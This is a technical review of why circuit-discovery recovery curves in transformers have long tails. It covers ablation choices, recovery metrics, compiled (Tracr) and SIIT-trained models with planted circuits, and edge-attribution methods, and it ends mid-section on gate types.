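# Loss recovery tails in models with known ground-truth circuits

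## Recovery curves, tails and why a known circuit helps

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Much of their work is on transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. They look for a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that carries out one task, and test a candidate by disabling everything else and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Often a few components restore most of the performance. The loss recovery tail is the long final stretch in which many more components are needed to recover the last few per cent.

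In an ordinary language model, nobody knows for certain which components belong to the circuit, so a tail has no obvious interpretation. The circuit is known for a small number of transformers because researchers specified it first and built the model around it, either by compiling a program into the weights (the Tracr compiler) or by training chosen components to follow a given algorithm (the SIIT method). Researchers can use these models to investigate whether the tail comes from the network itself or from the method used to find the circuit.

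### The transformer as a graph

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads move information between token positions, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. Every component reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) represents this as a directed graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge from node u to a later node v carries u's output to v's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, each node has an edge to everything downstream of it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this research, has 32,491 edges.

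Circuit size depends on whether nodes or edges are counted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats a node as equivalent to all of its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, a node has roughly 200 outgoing edges on average, so a circuit chosen node by node can never be as sparse as one chosen edge by edge.

The standard test task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given a prompt such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". Researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one.

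### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test a circuit by leaving it intact and ablating the rest of the model. Ablating a component means replacing its activations (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with values that should carry no information about the task. In 2022 Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* compared three ways of doing this. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over the dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the same component's activation on another input.

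These interventions test different claims. Redwood Research argued that the claim worth testing is usually only that a component's activations carry no information relevant to the task, even if the model relies on their staying in their normal range. Resampling keeps activations in that range but cuts their link to the current input, whereas the other two ablations can push the model into states it never otherwise enters. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates this problem with a regression model that happens to give larger answers whenever one irrelevant module is at its mean. Mean ablation therefore makes the module look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and harmful on data where it guesses too low.

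Hanna and colleagues pair each clean prompt with a corrupted twin that differs in the decisive detail. For IOI they replace the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, which leaves the two candidate answers about equally likely. They then run the model on the clean prompt and set the input of every node v to

input(v) = Σ over edges e = (u, v) of [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u ]

Here i_e is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, and z′_u is u's output on the corrupted prompt. z_u is u's output in the current run, which can differ from its output in the untouched model because u may have received some corrupted inputs. A node inside the circuit can therefore receive a mixture of inputs that never occurs in normal operation. The rule reproduces the full model on the clean prompt if every edge is in the circuit, and on the corrupted prompt if none are. A circuit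 is faithful if the model performs the task about as well as before when this rule ablates everything outside the circuit.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the choice of ablation matters. Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation to give results similar to their own. But *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing only the ablation could reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

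### From faithfulness to recovery

Recovery puts faithfulness on a common scale:

R(C) = (L_ablated − L_C) / (L_ablated − L_full)

L is the loss, a number that falls as the model does better. L_full is the loss of the whole model, L_ablated the loss with everything ablated, and L_C the loss with only the circuit C left intact. If those values were 1.0, 3.0 and 1.2, the circuit would close 1.8 of a gap of 2.0 and R would be 0.9. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness by a ratio of the same shape, with the logit difference m in place of the loss:

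f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. Setting L = −m turns one formula into the other.

The phrase "loss recovered" comes from causal scrubbing, which used a different zero point. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines 0% as the loss when labels are shuffled across the model's outputs. That loss is higher than that of a calibrated guess with no information, so an explanation can recover a respectable percentage and still leave the model doing worse than guessing the base rates. The appendix also notes that the percentage can exceed 100 or be negative, and calls it "not very meaningful as a fraction".

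Recovery can exceed 1 when some components work against the behaviour. In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the fully ablated model has 0, and one head lowers the score by 0.5. A circuit with everything except that head scores 3.5, a recovery of 1.17. Adding the head lowers recovery to 1.0, even though the circuit is now a more complete account of the model. Hanna and colleagues therefore rank edges by the absolute size of their scores, to keep components with negative effects in the circuit.

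Edges also interact. Wu and Barez (2025) note in *Query Circuits* that the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects. Adding an edge may give a clean input to a node whose other inputs are still corrupted, and the output can get worse until the missing edges are added too.

Recovery can also mislead because its denominator, the full model's clean score minus its corrupted score, can be small or negative. Wu and Barez scored a small Llama model on multiple-choice questions by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one. Because this gap is small, a 5,000-edge circuit that scored 0.10 had a recovery of 2.15. On another question, the model scored higher on the corrupted prompt (0.39) than on the clean one (0.17),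 so lower scores gave higher recovery. A circuit that scored 0.09, worse than the full model on either prompt, had a recovery of 1.32. Wu and Barez therefore use a bounded score that penalises a circuit equally for overshooting and undershooting the full model.

Odd values also occur on the standard task, IOI. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges that score below zero on the same type of IOI sentence used to find them. The scores are −0.12 for one ordering of the names and −0.85 for a version with three people.

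### The recovery curve and its tail

A discovery method begins by ranking edges. The exact approach corrupts one edge at a time and measures how much the score changes, which takes at least one run of the model per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, and a refinement, EAP-IG, averages those gradients over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. Adding edges in ranked order and computing R at each size gives the recovery curve. The curve always starts at 0 with no edges and ends at 1 with all of them, but its shape in between depends on the ranking. The tail is the part of the curve where many further edges each add little.

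Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured a pronounced tail. He trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens, one in the standard way and one adversarially, with small hostile perturbations added to its token embeddings. Both copies solved more than 99% of the IOI prompts. EAP-IG then needed the following numbers of edges:

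| Recovery reached | Edges, standard training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the standard model, about 3% of the edges are enough for 85% recovery, but reaching 95% takes up to half of the graph. The counts are coarse because Elimadi tested a limited set of sizes. The figure of 16,000 means that the true crossing is above 8,000 and no higher than 16,000.

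The table gives some support to the view that training produces the tail, since the tail is about eight times smaller after adversarial training with the same architecture, task and search method. But the curves don't show whether the adversarial model has a more compact mechanism or EAP-IG simply ranks its edges better. The second explanation is plausible because EAP-IG ranks edges by gradients, and earlier work links adversarial training to cleaner gradients. The evidence is also limited to a preprint by one independent author, on one architecture and one matched task, although the gap reappeared with a second training corpus (8,000 edges against 2,000 at 95%).

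Thresholds from different studies can't be compared directly either. Elimadi corrupts a prompt by swapping the two names, while Hanna and colleagues introduce a third. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 and a circuit has 2. If corruption gives the two names equal logits, the baseline is 0 and recovery is 0.67. If corruption reverses the difference to −3, the baseline is −3 and the same circuit score gives a recovery of 0.83. In practice, the circuit's score would change too. The last 5% of recovery can therefore be a different quantity in each study.

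Changing the search method also changes the curve, even when the model stays the same. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built from exact patching scores soon passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 when the logit difference guided the ranking. On subject–verb agreement, EAP returned completely unfaithful circuits until it was allowed 1,000 edges, partly because it kept choosing heads with no incoming edges, which then dropped out of the circuit.

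Wu and Barez found that on astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of those in the Llama model, before it beat a random selection. They reasoned that either such questions need that many edges or the method cannot find the right few. To decide, they wrote nine paraphrases of each question, built a circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the one that best matched the full model on the original. Across their exam questions, circuits with 5,000 edges then averaged 0.6 on their bounded score, a level that plain EAP-IG reached only at 200,000 edges. They concluded that the method was at fault. That is fair for most of the behaviour, but a score of 0.6 is far from recovering the last few per cent, and keeping the best of ten circuits will select some that scored well by chance.

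Testing which edges are necessary does not explain why a recovery curve has a long tail. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), corrupting the 20 top-ranked edges pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested, yet the circuits sufficient to restore the behaviour were often large and spread out. A small set of edges can therefore be indispensable even when recovery has a long tail. The remaining edges might make small contributions of their own, or they might matter only because the test has corrupted everything around them.

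A circuit with near-perfect recovery may not be the right one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as when two different circuits both keep the model's accuracy within a small tolerance of the original. When this happens, we can't identify the mechanism from a good score alone.

### Splitting the shortfall

A known circuit supplies the missing reference point. Mueller and colleagues observe that in a realistic network nobody can say in advance what the best attainable score is, whereas a known circuit lets one check directly which edges a method got right. It also allows a comparison of recoveries. Call the planted circuit P, let k be its number of edges, and let S_k be the circuit of the same size that a method returns. Then

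1 − R(S_k) = [1 − R(P)] + [R(P) − R(S_k)]

The left side is the method's total shortfall. The first bracket is the planted-circuit shortfall, the recovery still missing when exactly the right edges stay intact. The second is the search shortfall, the recovery lost by choosing other edges. The equation holds because R(P) cancels, but all the recoveries must be measured with the same prompts, loss and ablation. This report introduces the split to compare results across studies, and none of the works cited above uses it.

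Suppose a model has 40 edges, 5 of which form the planted circuit. With those 5 intact, recovery is 0.96, but a discovery method's best 5 edges recover only 0.78. Of the total shortfall of 0.22, 0.04 comes from the planted circuit itself and 0.18 from the search. The method may have found four of the planted edges and ranked the fifth 17th. Its recovery curve could then rise slowly until the 17th edge was added, and anyone who did not know the planted circuit would see a tail and might conclude that the model spreads its computation widely. If the planted circuit had recovered only 0.80, the same shortfall would split into 0.20 from the circuit and 0.02 from the search, so finding all 5 planted edges would improve recovery by only 0.02.

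The first term combines two possible effects. The ablation may remove useful computation that training left outside the planted circuit, or it may disturb the planted circuit itself by feeding it combinations of values that never occur together in normal running. A planted-circuit shortfall of 0.04 could come from either effect or both, and the two can change the shortfall in opposite directions.

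The second term can be negative. If the method's 5 edges recovered 0.98, the split would be 0.02 = 0.04 − 0.02. A method that optimises recovery may leave out a planted edge that lowers the score, or include a route outside the planted circuit that recovers more under ablation. It would then score higher than the planted circuit on recovery while identifying the wrong mechanism.

There are two rival explanations of the tail. The first is that the mechanism is compact, but search methods rank some of its edges too low and ablation disturbs the ones they find. The second is that training spreads small but real contributions over many components, so no compact circuit could restore the last few per cent, however good the search. No single published study appears to have fully tested these explanations against each other in models with planted circuits, so the evidence has to come from measurements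 made for other purposes.

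## How a known circuit is built into a transformer

In a compiled model, nothing outside the circuit should affect the output, because the compiler sets every weight without training. A model trained to contain a circuit has more realistic weights, but training only discourages the other components from contributing. Whatever they still contribute could show up as a tail.

### The RASP language

Compilation starts from RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed it so that a program can only do things that a transformer can also do. A RASP program works on sequences of the same length as the input. It starts with two of them: `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It can build new sequences in two ways:

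- An elementwise operation computes each entry from the entries at the same position. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- A select–aggregate pair moves information between positions. Select compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. Aggregate then averages, for each position, the values at the positions that select marked for it.

These operations match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation corresponds to an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Select corresponds to a head's attention pattern, which determines the positions the head reads from. Aggregate corresponds to the head's averaging over those positions. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program therefore sets an upper limit on the number of heads and layers its task requires.

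A short program called `frac_prevs` computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third line averages the selected values, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

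### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how large a transformer a task needs, and then trained one of that size. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, removed the training. Their compiler sets every weight directly, in six steps:

1. **Build a graph.** Tracr traces the program into a graph that runs from `tokens` and `indices` to the output, with a node for each operation.
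2. **List the possible values.** The vocabulary and the input length are finite, so each sequence can take only finitely many values. `is_x` is always 0 or 1. For inputs of up to three tokens, `frac_prevs` is always 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr's shortcuts sometimes list values that never occur, but they don't miss any that do.
3. **Translate each operation separately.** The comparison in `is_x` becomes an MLP. The select–aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
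4. **Assign the blocks to layers.** Attention and MLP layers alternate, and each block has to come after the blocks it depends on. The head needs `is_x`, so the MLP goes in the first MLP layer and the head in the second attention layer. This leaves the first attention layer and the last MLP with nothing to do.
5. **Lay out the residual stream.** Tracr gives each sequence its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them from the first layer to the last. The `frac_prevs` model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, which encode the tokens and positions and include a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.
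6. **Assemble the weight matrices.** Tracr merges blocks that run in parallel and splits each head's weights into the usual query, key, value and output matrices.

When the model runs on x, a, c, x, the first attention layer changes nothing. The first MLP writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension at both positions that hold an x. The second attention layer writes the four fractions into the `frac_prevs` dimension, and the last MLP again changes nothing.

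The attention head only approximates the RASP operation, because its weights come from a softmax, which never gives a position exactly zero weight. Tracr gets close by multiplying the attention scores by 100, so an unselected position has about e⁻¹⁰⁰ (4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) times the weight of a selected one. Positions that select nothing attend by default to a marker at the start of the sequence.

Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the whole residual stream before a component reads it. This matters for tails because, with rescaling, anything written to one dimension would slightly change what every later component reads from the others.

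### Why a compiled model should have no diffuse remainder

The `frac_prevs` model is small enough to check edge by edge. It has six nodes: the input embedding, two attention layers with one head each, two MLPs and the output. If each node has a single input, there are 15 edges, and only four of them do any work:

- embedding to first MLP, which carries the tokens
- embedding to second attention head, which carries the positions
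- first MLP to second attention head, which carries `is_x`
- second attention head to output, which carries the answer.

The first attention head and the last MLP write zero on every input, so zero, mean and resample ablation would all replace their output with zero. Other edges carry numbers that the receiving node never reads. For example, the first MLP's output reaches the final output layer, but that layer reads only the `frac_prevs` dimension.

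Leaving the four working edges intact should therefore reproduce the full model's output, apart from rounding, so the planted-circuit shortfall should be zero. If a discovery method's recovery curve has a tail on such a model, the method must have ranked some of the working edges too low.

However, a low rank isn't always a mistake. If the clean and corrupted inputs have the same length, the positions are identical in both, and so is everything the second head reads directly from the embedding. Resampling that edge changes nothing, so a method that scores edges by their effect will rank it at the bottom. This doesn't reduce recovery, because the corrupted edge still carries the right positions, but the method scores lower when its edges are compared with the planted circuit.

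Compiled models are never trained, so they can't test the rival explanation that training spreads small contributions over many components. RASP also excludes the most likely form of such contributions. Lindner and colleagues note that circuits in real language models often contain components that raise or lower the probability of particular tokens, and that RASP can't express this kind of computation. In RASP, attention also either selects a position or doesn't.

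### Compressing a compiled model

Reserving separate dimensions for every variable is wasteful, and ordinary models don't appear to do it. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried squeezing the residual stream of compiled models from D dimensions into a smaller number d. They added one matrix W, of size D × d, which the model applies whenever a component writes to the residual stream. It applies the transpose of W whenever a component reads. They froze all the other weights and trained only W, for 300,000 steps, to minimise the sum of two losses:

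L_out = loss(f(x), f̂_W(x))

L_layer = Σ over layers i of (h_i(x) − ĥ_W,i(x))²

Here f is the compiled model's output, h_i is the output of its layer i, and the hats mark the same quantities in the compressed model. The first loss trains the compressed model to give the right answer, and the second trains it to get there through the same intermediate results.

The `frac_prevs` model performed about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14, but got worse below that. With 8 dimensions, W kept the variables that the task depends on (the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly separate. It dropped the tokens a, b and c, which don't need to be told apart for this task. It stored the positions in overlapping directions (superposition). The overlap does little harm because each token has only one position, so two position codes are never active together.

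Compression may cause small stray effects in a compiled model. When two variables overlap, a component that reads one also picks up a little of the other, so an edge that used to carry nothing useful may now have a slight influence. But compression doesn't make idle components active. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that components that are completely zero stay in the compressed model, so compression can't explain a tail that needs many extra nodes.

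A second experiment showed that training can easily alter a known mechanism. The `sort_unique` program sorts distinct numbers by computing each number's target position and then moving it there. The compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the models encode the target position. The compiled model uses one dimension per possible position, whereas the compressed model had apparently switched to a single number. This happened even though training could change only W and the second loss penalised departures from the original. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the model exactly.

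### TracrBench

Tests of discovery methods need many models, and RASP programs are slow to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs and their compiled transformers. They first asked GPT-4 to write each program, but it got only 49 right, so they wrote the rest by hand. Their checks included running each program and its compiled transformer on 1,000 inputs and comparing their outputs with those of an ordinary Python function.

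Most of the programs are simple, with 3 to 10 RASP operations, but a few have as many as 43. The largest transformers have 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because compiled weights are much sparser and simpler than trained ones, and a method tuned on compiled models might not work on other models.

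### Interchange intervention training

To get a known circuit with more natural weights, researchers have to train the model and control what it learns. Interchange intervention training (IIT) does this with the same operation as resample ablation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts with a high-level algorithm H, such as a short program, and a network N, then aligns each variable V in H with a set of nodes Π(V) in N.

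They then take two inputs, a base b and a source s. They run the algorithm on b, but give V the value it would have on s. They do the same in the network, replacing the activations of Π(V) with those from s. If Π(V) really plays the role of V, the two outputs should match. The loss measures how far apart they are:

L_IIT = Σ over b, s of Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

IntInv stands for the output after the swap. If this loss reaches zero, the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output under every swap. Geiger and colleagues don't expect zero loss in practice, so they also report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

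A tiny network that computes "a and b" from two inputs, each 0 or 1, illustrates the method. Its first hidden unit should carry a, and its second should carry b. At the start, the first unit computes 0.45a + 0.05b and the second computes 0.05a + 0.5b. The network outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1, which gives the correct answer for all four possible inputs.

In one test, the base is a = 0, b = 1, and the first unit takes its value from the source a = 1, b = 0. The algorithm now has a = 1 and b = 1, so it outputs "true". The network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". The network fails 6 of the 32 possible tests, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. One training step raises the IIA to 100%.

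But after that step, each hidden unit still carries 0.05 times the wrong input. Suppose a and b are both 1, and we replace the first unit's value with the value it has on the source input a = 1, b = 0. This should make no difference, since a is 1 in both inputs. With the published weights, the network's score falls from 0.23 to 0.18. The answer is still "true", so the accuracy stays at 100%, but a recovery curve based on scores would show the drop.

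A more serious flaw in IIT is that it never intervenes on nodes that have no counterpart in the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The network can answer every input correctly and pass every IIT test while the two nodes outside the circuit still affect the output.

Suppose the aligned node outputs 3x + 2, and the two unaligned nodes output x and −x. The total is always correct. If we replace the aligned node's value with the one from source s, the total becomes 3s + 2, which matches the algorithm, because the other two nodes cancel. But if we replace only the node that outputs x, a swap that IIT never includes, the total on base b becomes 2b + s + 2, which is wrong unless s = b.

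### Strict interchange intervention training

Gupta and colleagues fixed the flaw with a stricter version of the method, SIIT. It adds a strictness loss, which applies the same kind of swap to an unaligned node U:

L_strict = Σ over b, s of Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

where y_b is the correct answer for the base input. Swapping an unaligned node should leave the answer unchanged, so the loss penalises any node that alters it. A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the network's ordinary output with the correct answer. It keeps the network from learning to do well only under swaps.

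For each pair of inputs, the training procedure picks one of the algorithm's variables at random and updates the model on the IIT loss. It then picks one unaligned node and updates on the strictness loss, then updates on the behaviour loss. The IIT and behaviour losses have a weight of 1, and the strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In a sweep over four tasks, Gupta and colleagues found that unaligned nodes affected the answer more often when the strictness weight was too low, and that IIA fell when it was too high.

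For most models, the algorithm H is a Tracr transformer. The trained network has the same number of layers but usually more heads, up to four per layer, so some heads lie outside the circuit. Each Tracr head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each Tracr MLP corresponds to the MLP in the same layer. Gupta and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512.

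They trained their 16 main models until both IIA and its strict counterpart, SIIA, reached 100% on held-out inputs. SIIA is the percentage of swaps of unaligned nodes that leave the output unchanged. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench, the resulting benchmark, has 86 models in three groups:

| Group | Models | Source of the circuit | Unaligned nodes swapped together in training |
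|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 16 | RASP programs written with GPT-4 | One |
| Later additions | 69 | 10 RASP programs written with GPT-4, 59 from TracrBench | Random subset, half on average |
| IOI | 1 | Simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2 small | One |

The IOI model has six layers with four heads each. The three steps of its circuit find the repeated name, pass that information on, and raise the score of every other name. The planted circuit is coarse because each step corresponds to a whole layer rather than a particular head.

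The other planted circuits are very small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds a test for AI agents from 84 InterpBench circuits and labels 163 components in them, about two per circuit. The models are small too. A two-layer transformer with four heads per layer has 110 edges, using the same counting method as for GPT-2 small. A tail in such a model can be at most about a hundred edges long, so only its shape can be compared with the tails in language models.

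In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reviewed the tasks that were public at the time and reported that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five tasks, including `frac_prevs`, to be the most robust.

SIIT sometimes fails to plant a circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more TracrBench programs. For 21 of them, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left 8 usable models. InterpBench had already taken 59 of the 121 programs, so the remaining ones may have been harder than average. Still, the result suggests that models with planted circuits over-represent algorithms that gradient descent can easily fit into a few chosen components. If training tends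 to spread other algorithms across more components, these models would understate the tail.

Researchers also apply the method with looser standards. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, then used Gupta and colleagues' technique to produce 100 transformers from each program. All 600 had at least 96% accuracy. That was enough to test whether two models implement the same algorithm, but a study of the last few per cent of recovery would need models with far fewer errors.

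### What SIIT leaves unconstrained

An unaligned node can still add a constant to the output. Suppose a spare head adds 0.5 to the score of one answer on every input. Swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, so the strictness loss does not penalize it. Mean ablation also changes nothing, but zero ablation removes the 0.5, so whether the head counts as part of the tail depends on the ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that unaligned nodes can add a constant, and note that such a node only has to be constant on inputs from the task and may behave differently on others.

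A model can also meet the 100% targets while its unaligned nodes make small contributions that vary with the input. In an invented example, a model answers "yes" when its score is above zero. The planted circuit adds 1.0 on "yes" inputs and −1.0 on "no" inputs. Ten unaligned nodes each add 0.05 on "yes" inputs and −0.05 on "no" inputs, so the full score on a "yes" input is 1.5. Swapping one of these nodes for its value on a "no" input lowers the score to 1.4, and the answer is still "yes". Swapping the planted circuit instead lowers the score to −0.5, which changes the answer to "no", as the algorithm requires. IIA and SIIA are therefore both 100%.

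But swapping all ten unaligned nodes at once gives a score of 0.5. The fully ablated model scores −1.5, so the planted circuit's recovery is 2.0 / 3.0, or 67%. Restoring the ten nodes one at a time adds 3.3 percentage points each, which produces a tail. The strictness loss discourages such contributions because it depends on the score as well as the answer. But training stops when the accuracies reach 100%, which may happen before the contributions disappear.

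SIIT also tests whole nodes, not the connections between them. Two aligned nodes could exchange information along an edge that the original program lacks, as long as the output after each swap was right. SIIT doesn't control what happens inside a head either. Gupta and colleagues note that a model may solve its task through a head's attention pattern, the information the head moves, or both.

### Backup behaviour and joint sampling

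Another weakness of the original strictness loss is that it swaps only one unaligned node at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso worried that this could allow backup behaviour, in which one component takes over when another fails. They imagined a model with one attention head and one MLP in the circuit, and two spare heads. Both spare heads might learn to do the same job as the circuit's head. The MLP could then compare the heads' outputs with the input and ignore whichever head had been swapped. Swapping either spare head alone would not change the model's output, because the other would still be working.

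Testing a planted circuit means ablating everything outside it at once, a case the original strictness loss never covers when there are several unaligned nodes. In that test, both spare heads would fail together, and the MLP might stop working properly. So the planted-circuit shortfall could be large even in a model with an SIIA of 100%. Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculated about this but did not show that any InterpBench model behaves this way.

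Their remedy was to include each unaligned node in the swap with a probability of 50% and replace all the chosen nodes together, so the model can't rely on any particular unaligned node being intact. However, this rarely tests the circuit in full isolation, with every unaligned node swapped. A two-layer model with four heads per layer has eight heads and two MLPs. If two of these ten nodes form the circuit, the other eight are all swapped together in only one draw in 256 on average.

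Anders and Garriga-Alonso also replaced the three separate weight updates with one update on the combined loss. Gupta and colleagues had found that a single update worked less well, but it succeeded once the optimiser gave less weight to past steps. Anders and Garriga-Alonso also lowered the learning rate gradually during training. They still listed as an open question how to show that the unused nodes contribute nothing meaningful.

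Gupta and colleagues adopted joint sampling and the single update for the 69 later models. Some of these models fall slightly short of the original targets. For example, one that counts how often each token occurs has an IIA of 99.92% and an SIIA of 99.62%. But their published evaluation used the 16 main models and the IOI model, all trained with the one-at-a-time method.

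## The case that search and measurement create the tail

A compact circuit produces a short recovery curve only if the search method ranks the circuit's edges near the top and the ablation leaves those edges working much as they do in the full model. Either condition can fail without anyone making a mistake, and small worked examples can show how.

### When gradients miss an important edge

An edge's true effect is the change in loss when a researcher corrupts that edge and no other. EAP estimates it from a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as an activation changes. For an edge e from node u to node v, the score is

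EAP(e) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(s)

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L(s) is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt s. Scoring all the edges takes one forward pass on the corrupted prompt and one forward and one backward pass on the clean prompt.

The estimate is accurate if the gradient stays the same from the clean value to the corrupted one. Suppose an edge carries a single number x, and the loss is L = max(0, 1 − x). On the clean prompt, x is 2 and the loss is 0. On the corrupted prompt, x is 0 and the loss is 1, so the true effect is 1. But the loss is flat around x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the EAP score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. EAP therefore ranks this edge alongside edges that do nothing. The edge is saturated, meaning x is so far above the level the model needs that a slight reduction doesn't change the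 loss.

EAP-IG avoids this by averaging the gradient over m points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

EAP-IG(e) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ over k = 1, …, m of ∇_v L( s′ + (k/m)(s − s′) )

In this formula, s and s′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, because prompts can only be blended as numbers. In the example, the gradient is −1 when x is below 1 and 0 when it is above. Its average over the whole path is −1/2, so the score is (−2) × (−1/2) = 1, which is correct. The score is less accurate when the average is taken over only a few points. Hanna and colleagues use five, which puts x at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at two of these points, so the score is 0.8.

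In a real network, EAP-IG estimates the effect of corrupting one edge less directly. Each intermediate point blends the clean and corrupted versions of the entire prompt, so every activation is partly corrupted at once. The embeddings move in a straight line between the two versions, but activations deeper in the network may not.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges and went up to 2,000 if none of these was faithful. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. The gap was about 0.1 for small circuits when the model had to complete a range of years with a later year, and at least 0.2 at every size when it had to name a capital's country. On subject–verb agreement, where EAP failed almost completely, the other methods all gave a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP,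 which faithful circuits for that task need.

The loss used for scoring also mattered. EAP-IG can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predicted probabilities are from the original's. Plain EAP can't, because the two sets of predictions are identical on the clean prompt and the gradient is zero. On IOI, EAP-IG fell far short of exact patching when it used the logit difference, but not when it used KL divergence. The model and the faithfulness test were the same, so the early plateau on that task came from the scoring.

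The gap between EAP and EAP-IG was also large on hypernymy, where the model must complete a phrase such as "diamonds, and other" with the right category. By 2,000 edges, about 6% of the model's total, EAP-IG with KL divergence had recovered all of the performance and EAP only about half. A researcher who had tried only EAP would have seen a long tail that a better ranking of the edges avoids.

These results are less helpful for the last few per cent of recovery. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching scores than EAP's did, but its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the exact one, and was generally better only among the top 50 or so. The length of a tail depends on the order of the edges further down, where EAP-IG has no clear advantage. Hanna and colleagues considered rank agreement across all edges a flawed measure because most edges barely matter. That is reasonable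 for a circuit with 85% recovery but less so for one with 99%.

### OR gates and AND gates

Exact patching also has a weakness, because it tests edges one at a time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways edges can combine at the receiving node. In an OR gate, any one edge is enough; in an AND gate, all of them are necessary; and in an ADDER gate, each contributes separately to a sum.

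They illustrate the gates with a one-layer transformer that has two attention heads. Each head outputs 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and an MLP then applies a simple function to their sum x:

| Heads intact | x | OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | AND: max(0, x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

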